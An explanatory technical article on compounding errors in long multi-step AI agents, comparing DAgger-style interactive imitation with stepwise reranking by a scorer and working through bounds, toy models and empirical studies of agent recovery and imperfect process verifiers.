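# Can stepwise reranking stop compounding errors in long multi-step agents?

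## How errors accumulate over many steps, and two ways to fight them

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task through a sequence of decisions, each of which changes the situation it faces next. Examples include a robot arm that clears a table and a language model that repairs a bug by searching files, editing code and running tests. A small mistake can put the agent in a situation unlike its training data, where it is more likely to make another mistake and move even further from that data. Researchers call this problem compounding error, and it doesn't affect a program that makes only a single prediction.

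The weakness matters more as tasks get longer, and people give longer tasks to more capable models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at the evaluation group METR found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models' capabilities relevant to AI research and development are rising fast and getting harder to measure.

One remedy, from imitation learning research around 2010, is to let the agent make mistakes, have an expert show what to do in the situations that result, and train the agent on those corrections. A more recent remedy, stepwise reranking, draws several possible actions from the model at every step, has a second model score them, and executes only the highest-scoring one. It is attractive because it requires neither an expert nor retraining the agent, but it could improve the agent without stopping errors from compounding.

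### Policies, states and runs

The *policy* is the model that chooses actions. The *state* is everything the policy takes as input when it chooses. A *run* is one complete attempt at a task, and the *horizon*, T, is the number of decisions in a run.

ALVINN, an early self-driving system, had a very simple robot policy. Lecture slides from the University of Washington describe a three-layer neural network that took in a 30-by-32-pixel image and output a steering command. The image is the state, the command is the action, and a drive down a stretch of road is a run. If the network steered ten times a second, a one-minute drive would have a horizon of 600 decisions.

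A coding agent has a much larger state. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, define it as the task prompt plus every action and observation so far. Suppose the prompt is a bug report. The agent searches the repository for a function name, opens one of the files it finds, edits it, runs the tests, reads the output, and eventually submits a patch. The run succeeds if the patch passes the tests. If the agent edits the wrong file at step 6, that edit and the confusing test output that follows are part of the state from step 7 on.

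Both agents can learn by *behaviour cloning*, which records an expert doing the task and then uses ordinary supervised learning to train the policy to reproduce the expert's action in each recorded state. ALVINN needed about five minutes of training data per type of road. For a coding agent, the expert is usually a stronger language model whose runs are recorded.

The recordings contain only states that the expert reached. A competent driver stays in the lane, so the recordings have almost no images from the edge of the road with the car pointing at the ditch. A cloned policy that steers slightly wrong for a second or two will end up in that position, with almost no examples of what to do there. This movement into states unlike the training data is called *drift* (papers say covariate shift). Standard learning theory assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution,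 but that assumption fails here because the policy's own actions determine which states it reaches at test time.

### The quadratic argument

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed how much damage drift can do. In its setup, a cloned policy departs from the expert's choice with probability e at each step, measured in states the expert reaches. Each step has a loss between 0 and 1, so the worst possible total over T steps is T.

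Until its first mistake the policy is still on the expert's path, and the error rate e applies. After the first mistake nothing is certain. The training data said nothing about these states, and in the worst case the policy gets every remaining step wrong. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, write the informal version of the argument as a sum. The first mistake comes at step t with probability e(1 − e)^(t−1). It spoils that step and all later ones, T − t + 1 in total. Summing over every step at which the first mistake could come gives

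expected extra cost ≤ e·T + e(1 − e)·(T − 1) + … + e(1 − e)^(T−1)·1

The factors of (1 − e) only make the terms smaller. Dropping them leaves e times the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to T, which is eT(T + 1)/2. This is at most eT².

With e = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 0.001 × 100² = 10 lost steps per run on average. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the figure would be 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. The table shows the same comparison for other values of T, with e still at 0.001. A bound above T is uninformative, since a run has only T steps to lose.

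| Horizon T | Each mistake costs one step (eT) | First mistake loses all remaining steps (the full sum) | Bound (eT²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

If a policy is right 999 times in 1,000 in familiar situations, only about one 100-step run in ten contains a mistake, but a run with a mistake loses about half its steps on average. Over 1,000 steps, the same policy loses more than a third of its steps on average.

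This is a worst-case bound, not a prediction. It is tight in the sense that some problems do behave this way. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example from Kääriäinen in which a predictor learns to guess the next item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but at test time has to use its own previous guess. Their formula for that example gives about 4.7 expected mistakes at e = 0.001 and T = 100. But such examples don't show how a particular robot or codebase will behave, and researchers dispute how often quadratic growth occurs. Rajaraman and colleagues note that, after seeing a single expert run, behaviour cloning perfectly solves even the example that Ross and Bagnell built for their 2010 paper.

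How much errors accumulate depends heavily on whether they can be corrected. Ross and colleagues measure this with u, the largest extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. They prove that a policy with error rate e *in the states it reaches itself* has an extra cost of at most uTe. If a good driver can correct a steering error within three steps, u is about 3, and the bound at T = 100 and e = 0.001 is 0.3. If a robot drops a glass or a coding agent deletes the only copy of a file, no expert could repair the run, so u may be as large as T and the bound is again quadratic in T.

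### DAgger

The bound uTe grows only linearly with the horizon when u is small. But it requires a low error rate in the states the policy itself visits, and behaviour cloning trains on states the expert visits. Ross and colleagues designed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to train the policy on the states it visits. DAgger's training loop runs as follows.

1. Let a mixture of expert and learner act. At each step the expert's action goes through with probability β, and the learner's action otherwise. In the first round β is usually 1, so the first round just collects ordinary demonstrations.
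2. Ask the expert which action it would take in every state that the run visited, whoever was in control at the time.
3. Add these pairs of state and expert action to all the pairs from earlier rounds.
4. Train a new policy on the whole collection, lower β, and go back to step 1.

After the last round, keep whichever of the policies does best on validation data.

The mixing in step 1 is optional. It is meant to keep the first few policies, which were trained on little data, from filling the collection with mistakes that later policies would never make. Ross and colleagues found that the simplest schedule, in which the expert gives up control entirely after the first round, often works best.

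In the driving example, the cloned network drives in the second round. It drifts towards the ditch, and the expert labels the resulting image with a hard turn back to the road. The next policy trains on this pair of image and label, which no demonstration contained. If that policy drifts somewhere else, the following round adds those states too. The dataset therefore grows to cover the states the learner actually reaches, and the error rate that training reduces comes close to the policy's error rate when it drives on its own. Data from states reached by the policy being trained is called *on-policy data*.

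The guarantee requires the number of rounds to grow roughly in proportion to uT, and it covers at least one policy in the sequence, not necessarily the last. The e in the bound becomes the error rate of the best single policy on all the collected data, so more rounds will not help if no policy of the chosen kind can imitate the expert across all those states. Ross and colleagues first tested the method on a kart-racing game, with a human supplying the labels, and on Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planner supplying them. It outperformed the earlier approaches on both.

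Step 2 is the most demanding because an expert has to be available throughout training and give sensible answers in strange states. For language agents, a stronger model can do this job. The expert's labels don't always help, though. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that in the worst case, an expert whom the learner can question gives no better guarantee than recorded runs. DAgger is the standard example of *interactive imitation*, which covers any method where an expert labels or takes over during the learner's own runs.

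### Stepwise reranking

Reranking keeps a trained policy, the *base policy*, fixed and adds a *scorer* to it. The scorer is a model that ranks candidate actions, and papers also call it a verifier, critic, selector or reward model. *Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) presents a straightforward version for terminal agents, which type commands into a computer's command line.

1. Sample N candidate actions from the base policy, all from the same state.
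2. Have the scorer rank them, using the task and the history so far.
3. Execute the top candidate and discard the others.
4. Add the executed action and the resulting observation to the history, and repeat from the new state until the run ends.

If a command fails because a library is missing, the candidates for the next step might include installing the newest version, installing the version specified in the project's configuration, running the same command again, or reading the error log first. Only one of these will be executed. A wrong installation can hinder every later step, so Kang and colleagues check the candidates before execution. This makes scoring hard, because the scorer has to judge what a command would do without seeing its result. Kang and colleagues' main experiments use up to eight candidates per step and at most 64 steps, so a full-length run can involve 512 candidates,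 of which 64 are executed.

If reranking halves the error rate in familiar states from 0.001 to 0.0005, the quadratic bound at 100 steps falls from 10 to 5. But the bound still grows with the square of the horizon, and it reaches 10 again at about 141 steps. DAgger targets this quadratic growth by training on the states that follow a mistake. Reranking could do something similar only if, in those states, the base policy still proposes good actions and the scorer still picks them.

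Two other methods also spend extra computation when the agent is already in use, and discussions often lump them in with reranking.

*Whole-run selection* lets the base policy finish several complete runs and keeps the one that scores best. Eight runs of 50 steps take 400 sampled actions, the same number as reranking with eight candidates over 50 steps. Whole-run selection executes all 400, in eight fresh copies of the environment, while reranking executes only 50, in one copy. Each of the eight runs drifts as it would alone, and selection then discards the ones that ended badly. Reranking chooses actions during the run, so it can change which states the agent reaches later. But if it executes a bad action, the agent has to continue from the resulting state, whereas whole-run selection still has seven other runs to choose from. Whole-run selection needs an *outcome reward model*, which rates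 finished runs, while reranking needs a *process reward model*, which rates intermediate steps.

*Tree search* executes several actions from the same state, looks at where each one leads, then goes back and continues from the most promising branch. To go back, the system must be able to save and restore the state. This is trivial in chess and usually possible in a simulator, but impossible on a live shopping site once an order has gone through, or on a real table once a cup has tipped over. The number of executions also grows quickly. Trying eight actions at each of three successive steps takes 8 + 64 + 512 = 584 executions before the agent commits to its first move, so practical versions explore only part of the tree. Reranking gives up this lookahead but, as Kang and colleagues point out, needs only one instance of the environment.

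### Less drift, or just more successes?

Suppose reranking raises an agent's success rate on hundred-step tasks from 90% to 95%. Several different changes could explain this gain. The task may have one hard decision, such as which of two files contains the bug, and the agent hardly ever errs elsewhere. Reranking then raises the success rate by improving that one choice, and drift is not involved. Or the agent may have made one mistake per thousand steps, each fatal to the run, and now makes half as many. Fewer runs fail, but the agent is no better at recovering from a mistake. Or the agent may make mistakes as often as before but now recover from half of them. Only in this last case has the link from one mistake to the next weakened.

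Experiments on reranking need to measure drift itself, because a higher success rate doesn't show that drift fell. Direct evidence would be a comparison of the states in the agent's runs with those in its training data, or a count of how often the agent recovers after a mistake. Error rates at early and late steps also help, though late steps may simply be harder. A gain that widens on longer tasks is weaker evidence than it looks, because it can occur even if the agent is no better at recovering from mistakes. For example, if every mistake is fatal and reranking only halves the error rate per step from 0.001 to 0.0005, the success rate rises by about 5 percentage points at 100 steps and about 17 at 500.

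## What choosing among samples can change, and what it cannot

In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) treat stepwise reranking as one step of *policy improvement*, a standard operation in reinforcement learning. They derive a condition under which the reranked agent does at least as well as the base policy. The condition also shows where the scorer has to be accurate, which may not be in the states it was trained on.

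### Reranking as one step of policy improvement

If a run earns a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the *value* of a state, V(s), is the probability that the base policy completes the task when it acts alone from s onward. The *action-value*, Q(s, a), is the same probability when the agent first takes action a and the base policy makes every later decision. The *advantage*, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is positive if taking a gives a higher probability of success than letting the base policy choose the action in s.

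For example, a coding agent might have to choose between two files to edit. The base policy fixes the bug 80% of the time after opening the right file and 40% of the time after opening the wrong one. It opens each file half the time, so the value of the state before the choice is 0.6. Opening the right file has an advantage of +0.2, and opening the wrong one has an advantage of −0.2.

With four candidates, at least one opens the right file with probability 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 0.94. A perfect scorer therefore raises the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.775. Bhandari and colleagues call this increase of 0.175 the sampling gain. A real scorer loses part of it, and they call the loss the selection error. If the scorer picks the right file in 80% of the cases where the candidates disagree, the chance of success is 0.705, so the selection error is 0.07 and the net gain is 0.105. If the scorer picks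 at random, the chance of success stays at 0.6.

The same accounting works for a complete run. Follow the reranked agent and keep track of V, the base policy's chance of success from the current state. At the start, V is the base policy's success rate on the task. At the end it is 1 or 0, depending on whether the run succeeded. In between, each executed action changes V by its advantage, on average. Adding up the changes gives

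success rate with reranking − success rate of the base policy = expected sum of A(s, a) over the steps of the reranked agent's run

Bhandari and colleagues use Kakade and Langford's 2002 lemma to prove a version in which later rewards count for less. Their Proposition 2 follows directly and shows that the reranked agent is at least as good as the base policy if the actions it executes have non-negative advantage, on average, over the states the reranked agent visits. The scorer doesn't have to find the best candidate every time or assign numerical values to candidates. It can even choose worse actions than the base policy in some states if it chooses sufficiently better ones in others. Small advantages accumulate, so an average of 0.002 per step adds 10 percentage points over 50 steps, and an average of −0.002 subtracts 10.

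The improvement is a single step because Q is calculated as if the base policy takes over after the chosen action, even though the agent will rerank its next decision too. A scorer that estimates Q perfectly might reject a large code rewrite that the reranked agent could have finished, because the base policy alone usually botches such rewrites. Improving the agent further would require new estimates of Q for the reranked agent.

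An agent can also satisfy the condition without drifting any less, for example by making one early decision better.

### The scorer can drift too

The condition averages over the states that the reranked agent visits, but developers usually have to train the scorer on data from other runs, such as an expert's recorded runs or the base policy's own. Once the scorer is used to select actions, the agent takes actions that the base policy rarely took and reaches states that the training data may barely cover. Behaviour cloning has the same problem, but with the policy instead of the scorer. High accuracy on held-out data from the training runs therefore doesn't establish that the condition holds.

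Some evidence suggests that models judge agents' steps less accurately in long runs, where reranking is most needed. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests how well models judge the steps of tool-using agents. In the longest quarter of runs, their accuracy was 4 to 13 percentage points lower on individual steps and 11 to 22 points lower at finding the first error. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, asked six leading models to find the first mistake in recorded agent runs. The highest accuracy was 26.8% in software engineering and 32.3% in terminal work, and accuracy fell further on longer runs.

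Length and drift are related but distinct. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation task into one of eighty, so a long run is often one that went wrong. Finding a mistake in a finished run also differs from ranking candidates that start from the same state. These results are a reason to test scorers on the states that the reranked agent reaches, but they don't prove that scorers fail there.

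### Blind spots

A *blind spot* is a state in which every action the base policy is likely to sample is bad. For example, a coding agent that has misread a bug report may propose eight different edits to the same irrelevant module. The sampling gain is then close to zero, and even a perfect scorer can only choose the least bad edit.

Sampling more candidates helps when good actions are uncommon but not very rare. If a fraction p of the policy's samples are good, the probability that at least one of N is good is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At p = 0.1, eight candidates include a good one 57% of the time. At p = 0.001, eight candidates include a good one 0.8% of the time, and it takes 693 to reach an even chance. Whether a state is a blind spot therefore depends on N, but for very small p no practical N is large enough.

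Wang and colleagues' study gives a rough idea of how often agents would repeat an error if they tried again. They had an AI model read 95 failed runs from six systems of cooperating language-model agents. The model judged that restoring the agent's state to just before the error would have been enough to fix 35 runs, but that in 56 the agent would have repeated a faulty plan or policy. Nobody tested these judgements by resampling actions from those states.

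More encouragingly for reranking, the same annotations show that in 72% of the failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. A scorer that reads the whole history could use this evidence, provided at least one candidate acts on it. A scorer that looks far enough ahead could also keep the agent out of some blind spots by choosing an earlier action that leads elsewhere.

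### A worked model of drift and recovery

The numbers in this example are invented. An agent starts on track, in states that resemble its training data. At each step, the base policy leaves the track with probability 0.05. Blind spots account for 0.02 of this, and unlucky draws in states where most samples would have been fine account for the other 0.03.

A perfect scorer choosing among four candidates avoids nearly all of the unlucky draws. Outside blind spots, a sampled action is bad about 3% of the time, and four independent samples are all bad less than once in a million steps. The blind spots remain, so the agent now leaves the track with probability 0.02 per step, and going from four candidates to eight would change that very little.

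Reranking raises the chance of getting through 50 steps without a slip from 0.95⁵⁰, about 0.08, to 0.98⁵⁰, about 0.36. Over 200 steps, the chance with reranking is still only about 0.02. It still decays exponentially, but halves about every 34 steps instead of every 14.

So far we have assumed that a slip is permanent. Now suppose that when the agent is off track, each sampled action has a 0.1 probability of being one that would bring it back. In the long run, departures and returns balance, so the agent spends a share r/(r + q) of its time on track, where q is the probability of leaving the track per step and r is the probability of returning. The table gives this share for several scorers, all with N = 4.

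| Scorer | Leaves track, per step (q) | Returns, per step (r) | Average steps to return | Long-run share on track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base policy) | 0.05 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.67 |
| Perfect everywhere | 0.02 | 0.34 | 2.9 | 0.95 |
| Perfect on track, random off track | 0.02 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.83 |
| Random on track, perfect off track | 0.05 | 0.34 | 2.9 | 0.87 |
| Perfect on track, always prefers a non-recovering action off track | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.005 |

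A scorer that helps only while the agent is on track still improves on the base policy, because the agent slips less often, but recovering from each slip takes as many steps as before. A scorer that helps only with recovery does slightly better in this example.

The scorer in the last row is dangerous because it lets the agent recover only if all four candidates are recovering actions, which has a probability of 0.1⁴. A scorer trained only on clean expert runs might behave like this, because those runs contain no recoveries. A short test would not reveal the problem, since after 10 steps the agent with this scorer is on track with probability 0.82, against 0.73 for the base policy. By step 20 it is less likely to be on track than the base policy, and by step 200 it is almost always off track.

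Real tasks also include irreversible mistakes. Wang and colleagues add a third state for them in a similar model, also with illustrative numbers. A clean run picks up an error with probability 0.03 per step, and an uncorrected error becomes irreversible with probability 0.05 per step. Raising the recovery probability from 0 to 0.25 raises the chance of completing 100 steps without an irreversible error from about 0.1 to about 0.6. Even with a recovery probability of 0.25, the chance over 1,000 steps is about 0.01, so recovery can keep an agent on track indefinitely only if errors stay correctable.

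### How success falls on longer tasks

Success rates on real tasks give some indication of whether agents behave like the version of the model with recovery or the one without. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, reanalysed METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research engineering, for which METR had estimated how long a human takes. A constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve.

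Under this rule, every agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling a task's length squares the probability of success, so an agent that passes half of the one-hour tasks passes a quarter of the two-hour tasks. The longest task an agent can complete with 80% reliability is about a third as long as its half-life. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in that data, could complete 59-minute tasks with 50% reliability and 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the task, and that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

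Ord has since changed position, accepting in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) a newer analysis of METR's data that allows the failure rate to change with task length. Its parameter k is 1 if the rate is constant and less than 1 if it falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model, clustering around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. The table shows what these values imply for agents and people who all succeed half the time at the same task length.

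| Task length, relative to the 50% length | Constant rate (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Eight times | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

The falling rate could reflect recovery, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern, as Ord noted in a 2025 footnote. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and ten hours on the rest. It passes 72% of the one-hour tasks. A constant rate would predict that it passes about 4% of ten-hour tasks, but it passes 25%, even though it never recovers from an error. METR's data records whether each run succeeded, not what happened during it, so it can't separate the two explanations.

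By contrast, *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that reliability falls faster than linearly as tasks get longer, and infers that errors at different steps are positively correlated. It argues that this correlation makes long tasks much harder than independent errors would. But correlation alone doesn't imply that, because if the same number of mistakes is concentrated in fewer runs, more runs have none. We need to know whether one mistake *causes* the next, which requires examining the steps within each run.

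### Whether mistakes cause more mistakes

Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 runs of agents built on models such as Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini, using human-verified labels for each step in software engineering and terminal work. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in terminal work. After a wrong step, those rates were 40.4% and 58.1%.

An agent usually isn't back on track about two steps after a mistake, although these numbers could be read that way. The agent went on to solve the task in only 30.5% of the runs that contained a first mistake, and 84.1% of the failed software and terminal runs ended on a step labelled correct. A step can be sensible in itself and still build on an edit to the wrong file. A scorer that judges each action only by whether it looks reasonable could approve every step of such a run.

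Recovery depended strongly on feedback from the environment. Software agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. Terminal agents usually noticed their mistakes, yet solved the task only 19% of the time. Reranking looks more promising for software agents, since both the policy and the scorer can use the information from a failing test.

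These comparisons share a weakness that Wang and colleagues note in most of the evidence in this area. An agent makes more mistakes throughout a hard task, so wrong steps tend to follow wrong steps even if none causes another. Researchers can avoid this problem by inserting the mistakes themselves.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a dictionary that maps common words to integers. At every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. Almost all the models got the first turn right, but without step-by-step reasoning even the best of those first tested, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error.

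Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the history so that a chosen fraction of the earlier answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the new number properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy still fell as the fraction of wrong answers in the history rose, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Larger models did better with long error-free histories, but even those with over 200 billion parameters got worse when the history contained mistakes.

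Reasoning did remove this effect, at least on this task. Qwen3 models trained to think before answering were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may make models aim for success instead of continuing the pattern in their context, and the thinking from earlier turns was no longer in the history. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a later study on Qwen3 models, cites this result without disputing it.

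Failed attempts in the context can also lower reasoning models' performance on harder problems. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested 11 of these models on mathematics, science, code and puzzles, with one or two failed attempts at the same problem in the context. Performance typically dropped by 10 to 20%, even though the models were told to check each attempt before producing a new solution. On ten problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, one failed attempt lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65% to 41% and GPT-OSS-20B's from 52% to 18%. GPT-5 went from 89% to 88% and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99%, although both lost about 4 to 6 points on problems from the 2025 competition.

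The Qwen3 results don't necessarily conflict. Sinha and colleagues put bare wrong numbers in the history, while Cheng and colleagues put in whole wrong solutions, which give a model much more to imitate. An agent's history is closer to the second case, since it contains the agent's earlier commands, edits and often its explanations. Self-conditioning therefore varies, and the strongest models show little of it on these problems. But recovery rates are low in Rahman and colleagues' data, which also come from recent models, so self-conditioning may persist in agents.

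When the scorer rejects a mistaken candidate, the mistake never enters the history and cannot mislead the policy later, so reranking can weaken the link between one mistake and the next. But once a mistake gets through, the policy generates every candidate at the next step from a history that contains it. Cheng and colleagues found that models shown a failed attempt at a number puzzle wrote new solutions closer in structure to that attempt than solutions written without it. Telling the models that the attempt was wrong did not fix this.

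In the worked model, the four candidates recover independently, an assumption that Sinha and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt. A majority vote over several samples at each turn barely helped a non-reasoning model, which suggests that its samples tended to be wrong together. Suppose the average chance of recovery is still 0.1, but all four candidates recover in one off-track step out of ten and none does in the other nine. A perfect scorer then gets the agent back on track no faster than the base policy would alone, and the long-run share of time on track falls from 0.95 to 0.83, the same as with a scorer that picks at random whenever the agent is off track.

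## A proof that small scoring errors can accumulate as well

The scorers in the worked model were perfect, random or reliably wrong, but a trained scorer is more likely to be slightly wrong almost everywhere. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) proves that such small errors can add up over a long output instead of cancelling out. It also gives a remedy, but the remedy works by undoing earlier steps.

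The proof concerns text generation, where a base model writes a text of T tokens and the finished text receives a reward. The value of a partial text, like V in the previous section, is the average final reward if the base model writes the rest alone. *Weighted sampling* multiplies the base model's probability for each possible next token by the score of the text with that token added, then draws a token in proportion to the results.

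In the earlier choice between two equally likely files, an agent using weighted sampling opens the right one two-thirds of the time, because its value is 0.8 and the other's is 0.4. If the agent instead uses reranking with a perfect scorer, it opens the right file whenever that file is among the candidates.

On a pass/fail task, weighted sampling with exact values produces texts in the same proportions as running the base model repeatedly and keeping only the successes. Rohatgi and colleagues aim for these proportions because they preserve the base model's variety. Calculating exact values usually takes too much computation, so developers train a scorer to estimate them from sample completions.

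### A scorer that slightly overrates one letter

Suppose the base model picks each letter at random from a, b and c, and a text passes if it contains no c. The correct output is then a random string of a's and b's. A partial text without a c has a value of (2/3)^k when k letters remain, and a text with a c has a value of 0. The scorer returns these values, except that it multiplies the value by 1 + e whenever the latest letter is an a.

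Weighted sampling now picks a with probability (1 + e)/(2 + e) instead of 1/2. For e = 0.1, that is 0.524. The expected surplus of a's grows in proportion to T, but the random spread in a correct string grows only with √T, so the surplus eventually stands out. Rohatgi and colleagues measure the distortion by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. They prove that it grows at least in proportion to e√T until it is close to its maximum. For e = 0.1, their formula for the probability of an a gives these figures:

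| Length T | Average number of a's, correct | Average number of a's, with the scorer | Standard deviation | Distance from correct distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 5 | 0.19 |
| 400 | 200 | 209.5 | 10 | 0.37 |
| 1,600 | 800 | 838 | 20 | 0.66 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,238 | 50 | 0.98 |

Someone guessing which of the two distributions produced a single string can be right about 68% of the time when the string has 400 letters, and 99% when it has 10,000. At 10,000 letters, a string with equal numbers of a's and b's is about 85,000 times rarer than it should be.

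Even so, all these strings pass. The base model alone would avoid c for ten letters less than 2% of the time. With the flawed scorer, it always does, at any length. One extra a also doesn't make the next more likely, because the sampler picks each letter independently. The errors accumulate and distort the mix of outputs, but they don't cause failures, so this isn't compounding error.

The condition on the scorer also excludes the failure that matters most for agents, which is giving a hopeless state a positive score. If every score is within a fixed factor of the true value, a hopeless state, with a value of 0, must get a score of exactly 0. Weighted sampling then never enters a hopeless state on a pass/fail task. A trained scorer doesn't offer this protection because it can easily score a hopeless state above 0.

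Reranking eight candidates with the same scorer, by contrast, picks an a whenever there is one, so about 96% of the letters are a's. The size of e makes no difference, because an overrating of one part in a million changes the ranking just as much as one of 10%. A text fails when all eight candidates at some step are c's. This happens on average once in 6,561 steps, so about 6% of 400-letter texts fail, and even a perfect scorer could not prevent it.

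### A scorer that is one step late

The second example does lose reward. The base model writes random bits, and the reward is the share of 1s. The target balances this reward against staying close to the base model, and makes each bit a 1 with probability 0.73. The scorer is one step late, so it scores each text with the true value of that text without its last bit.

These scores are always within a factor of two of the truth, but adding a 0 and adding a 1 produce the same score, so weighted sampling chooses at random and earns an average reward of 0.5 instead of 0.73. Reranking would do no better, since all its candidates tie. One step later the score reflects the earlier bit, but by then every candidate contains that bit, so it raises or lowers all their scores together.

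Agents face the same delay when a mistake, such as a wrong installation, becomes visible only after the action. The scorer can then detect that the run has gone wrong, but reranking can help only if one of the next candidates repairs the damage.

### Scores that fit together

Some inaccurate scorers don't accumulate error. A scorer is *consistent* if its score for each partial text equals the average of its scores after one more token, weighted by the base model's probabilities. True values are always consistent. With e = 0.1, the scorer that overrates a's gives a text ending in b the correct value, but its scores after one more letter average 5% above that value, so it isn't consistent.

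A consistent scorer that is wrong about the task is still the exact value function of some other goal. Suppose that goal gives a reward of 1.1 to strings that start with a, 1 to strings that start with b, and 0 to any string that contains c. The scores are then 10% too high for every promising text that starts with a. This affects only the choice of the first letter, because afterwards the factor of 1.1 applies to all continuations and cancels. The distance from the correct distribution is therefore 0.024 at any length.

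More generally, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if a consistent scorer is always within a factor κ of the true value, the distance is at most √(2 ln κ), apart from a sampling error that more computation can reduce. Without consistency, their bound is T times as large for an output of T tokens. At κ = 1.1, the bound for a consistent scorer is 0.44 at any length, while the bound without consistency is uninformative from the third token on because it exceeds 1.

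One way to get consistent scores is to train a second policy and compute the scores from the ratio of its probabilities to the base model's. Scorers trained directly to predict outcomes are not guaranteed to be consistent.

Zhu and Lu (2026) show in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* that if a scorer's inconsistency is on the order of 1/T per step in a run of T steps, the computation needed for accurate sampling grows polynomially with length instead of exponentially. This is roughly because T errors of 1/T each multiply to a factor of at most about 2.7. By this standard, a scorer for 500-step runs has to be ten times as consistent as one for 50-step runs. They also prove that a single guided run without later correction can't reach arbitrary accuracy unless the scorer is perfect.

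### A random walk that can go back

Rohatgi and colleagues correct inconsistent scores with an algorithm called VGB, which sometimes deletes the latest token. At each move it does the following.

1. For each possible next token, multiply the base model's probability by the score of the extended text, as in weighted sampling.
2. Add the option of deleting the latest token, with a weight equal to the score of the current text.
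3. Choose one option in proportion to the weights, and repeat from the resulting text.

The version in the proofs also stays where it is half the time and runs for a fixed number of moves, while the practical version stops at the first finished text.

With the scorer that overrates a's, this walk still writes too many a's, but it deletes the latest letter about 51% of the time if it is an a and 49% if it is a b. With the late scorer, the score arrives too late to guide the choice of a bit, but the walk can still use it to undo that choice. It deletes a 0 about 65% of the time and a 1 about 41% of the time.

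If the reward for finished texts is exact, the two effects balance. The walk can enter or leave a finished text only through its last token, and the weight of that link depends on the final reward, not on any intermediate score. Errors in the intermediate scores therefore affect how long the walk takes, but not the proportions in which it eventually produces finished texts.

The main guarantee assumes that final rewards are exact and that scores are within a factor 1 + e of the true values. The number of moves then grows roughly as T²(1 + e)⁴. The walk may stop at an unfinished text, and restarting it until it finishes raises the total to about T³. A known modification reduces this to T². In the three-letter example with T = 100, T² is 10,000, whereas sampling whole texts from the base model until one passes would take about 4 × 10¹⁷ attempts.

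A second guarantee requires the scorer to be accurate only on average and doesn't require the exact final reward. It is weaker and takes up to about T⁵ moves, but it ensures that most texts from the target don't become far too rare. However, the scorer must be accurate on average over texts from the target, and developers usually train scorers on texts from the base model.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a scorer needs more than accuracy on the base model's texts. In their counterexample, only strings that begin with a long row of zeros earn any reward. A base model that writes random bits starts with 20 zeros about once in a million attempts, so the scorer can be worthless for everything after those zeros and still have an average error close to zero. An algorithm with no other source of information can't recover the target from such a scorer. The same risk applies to scorers for reranked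 agents.

### Brackets and test cases

The experiments used trained scorers, which aren't guaranteed to meet the proofs' conditions. In the most informative experiment, a small language model had to complete strings of balanced brackets from the Dyck grammar. Its training strings were 32 brackets long, and 80% of the brackets were square. The test string began with 16 round brackets, which was unusual, and the model rarely completed it correctly. Rohatgi and colleagues trained a scorer on 10,000 of the model's completions, then drew 3,000 completions with each method, without access to the true final reward.

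| Method | Average steps per completion | Valid completions | Different valid completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Weighted sampling | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Reranking, 4 candidates | 68 | 86.8% | 79 |
| Reranking, 8 candidates | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
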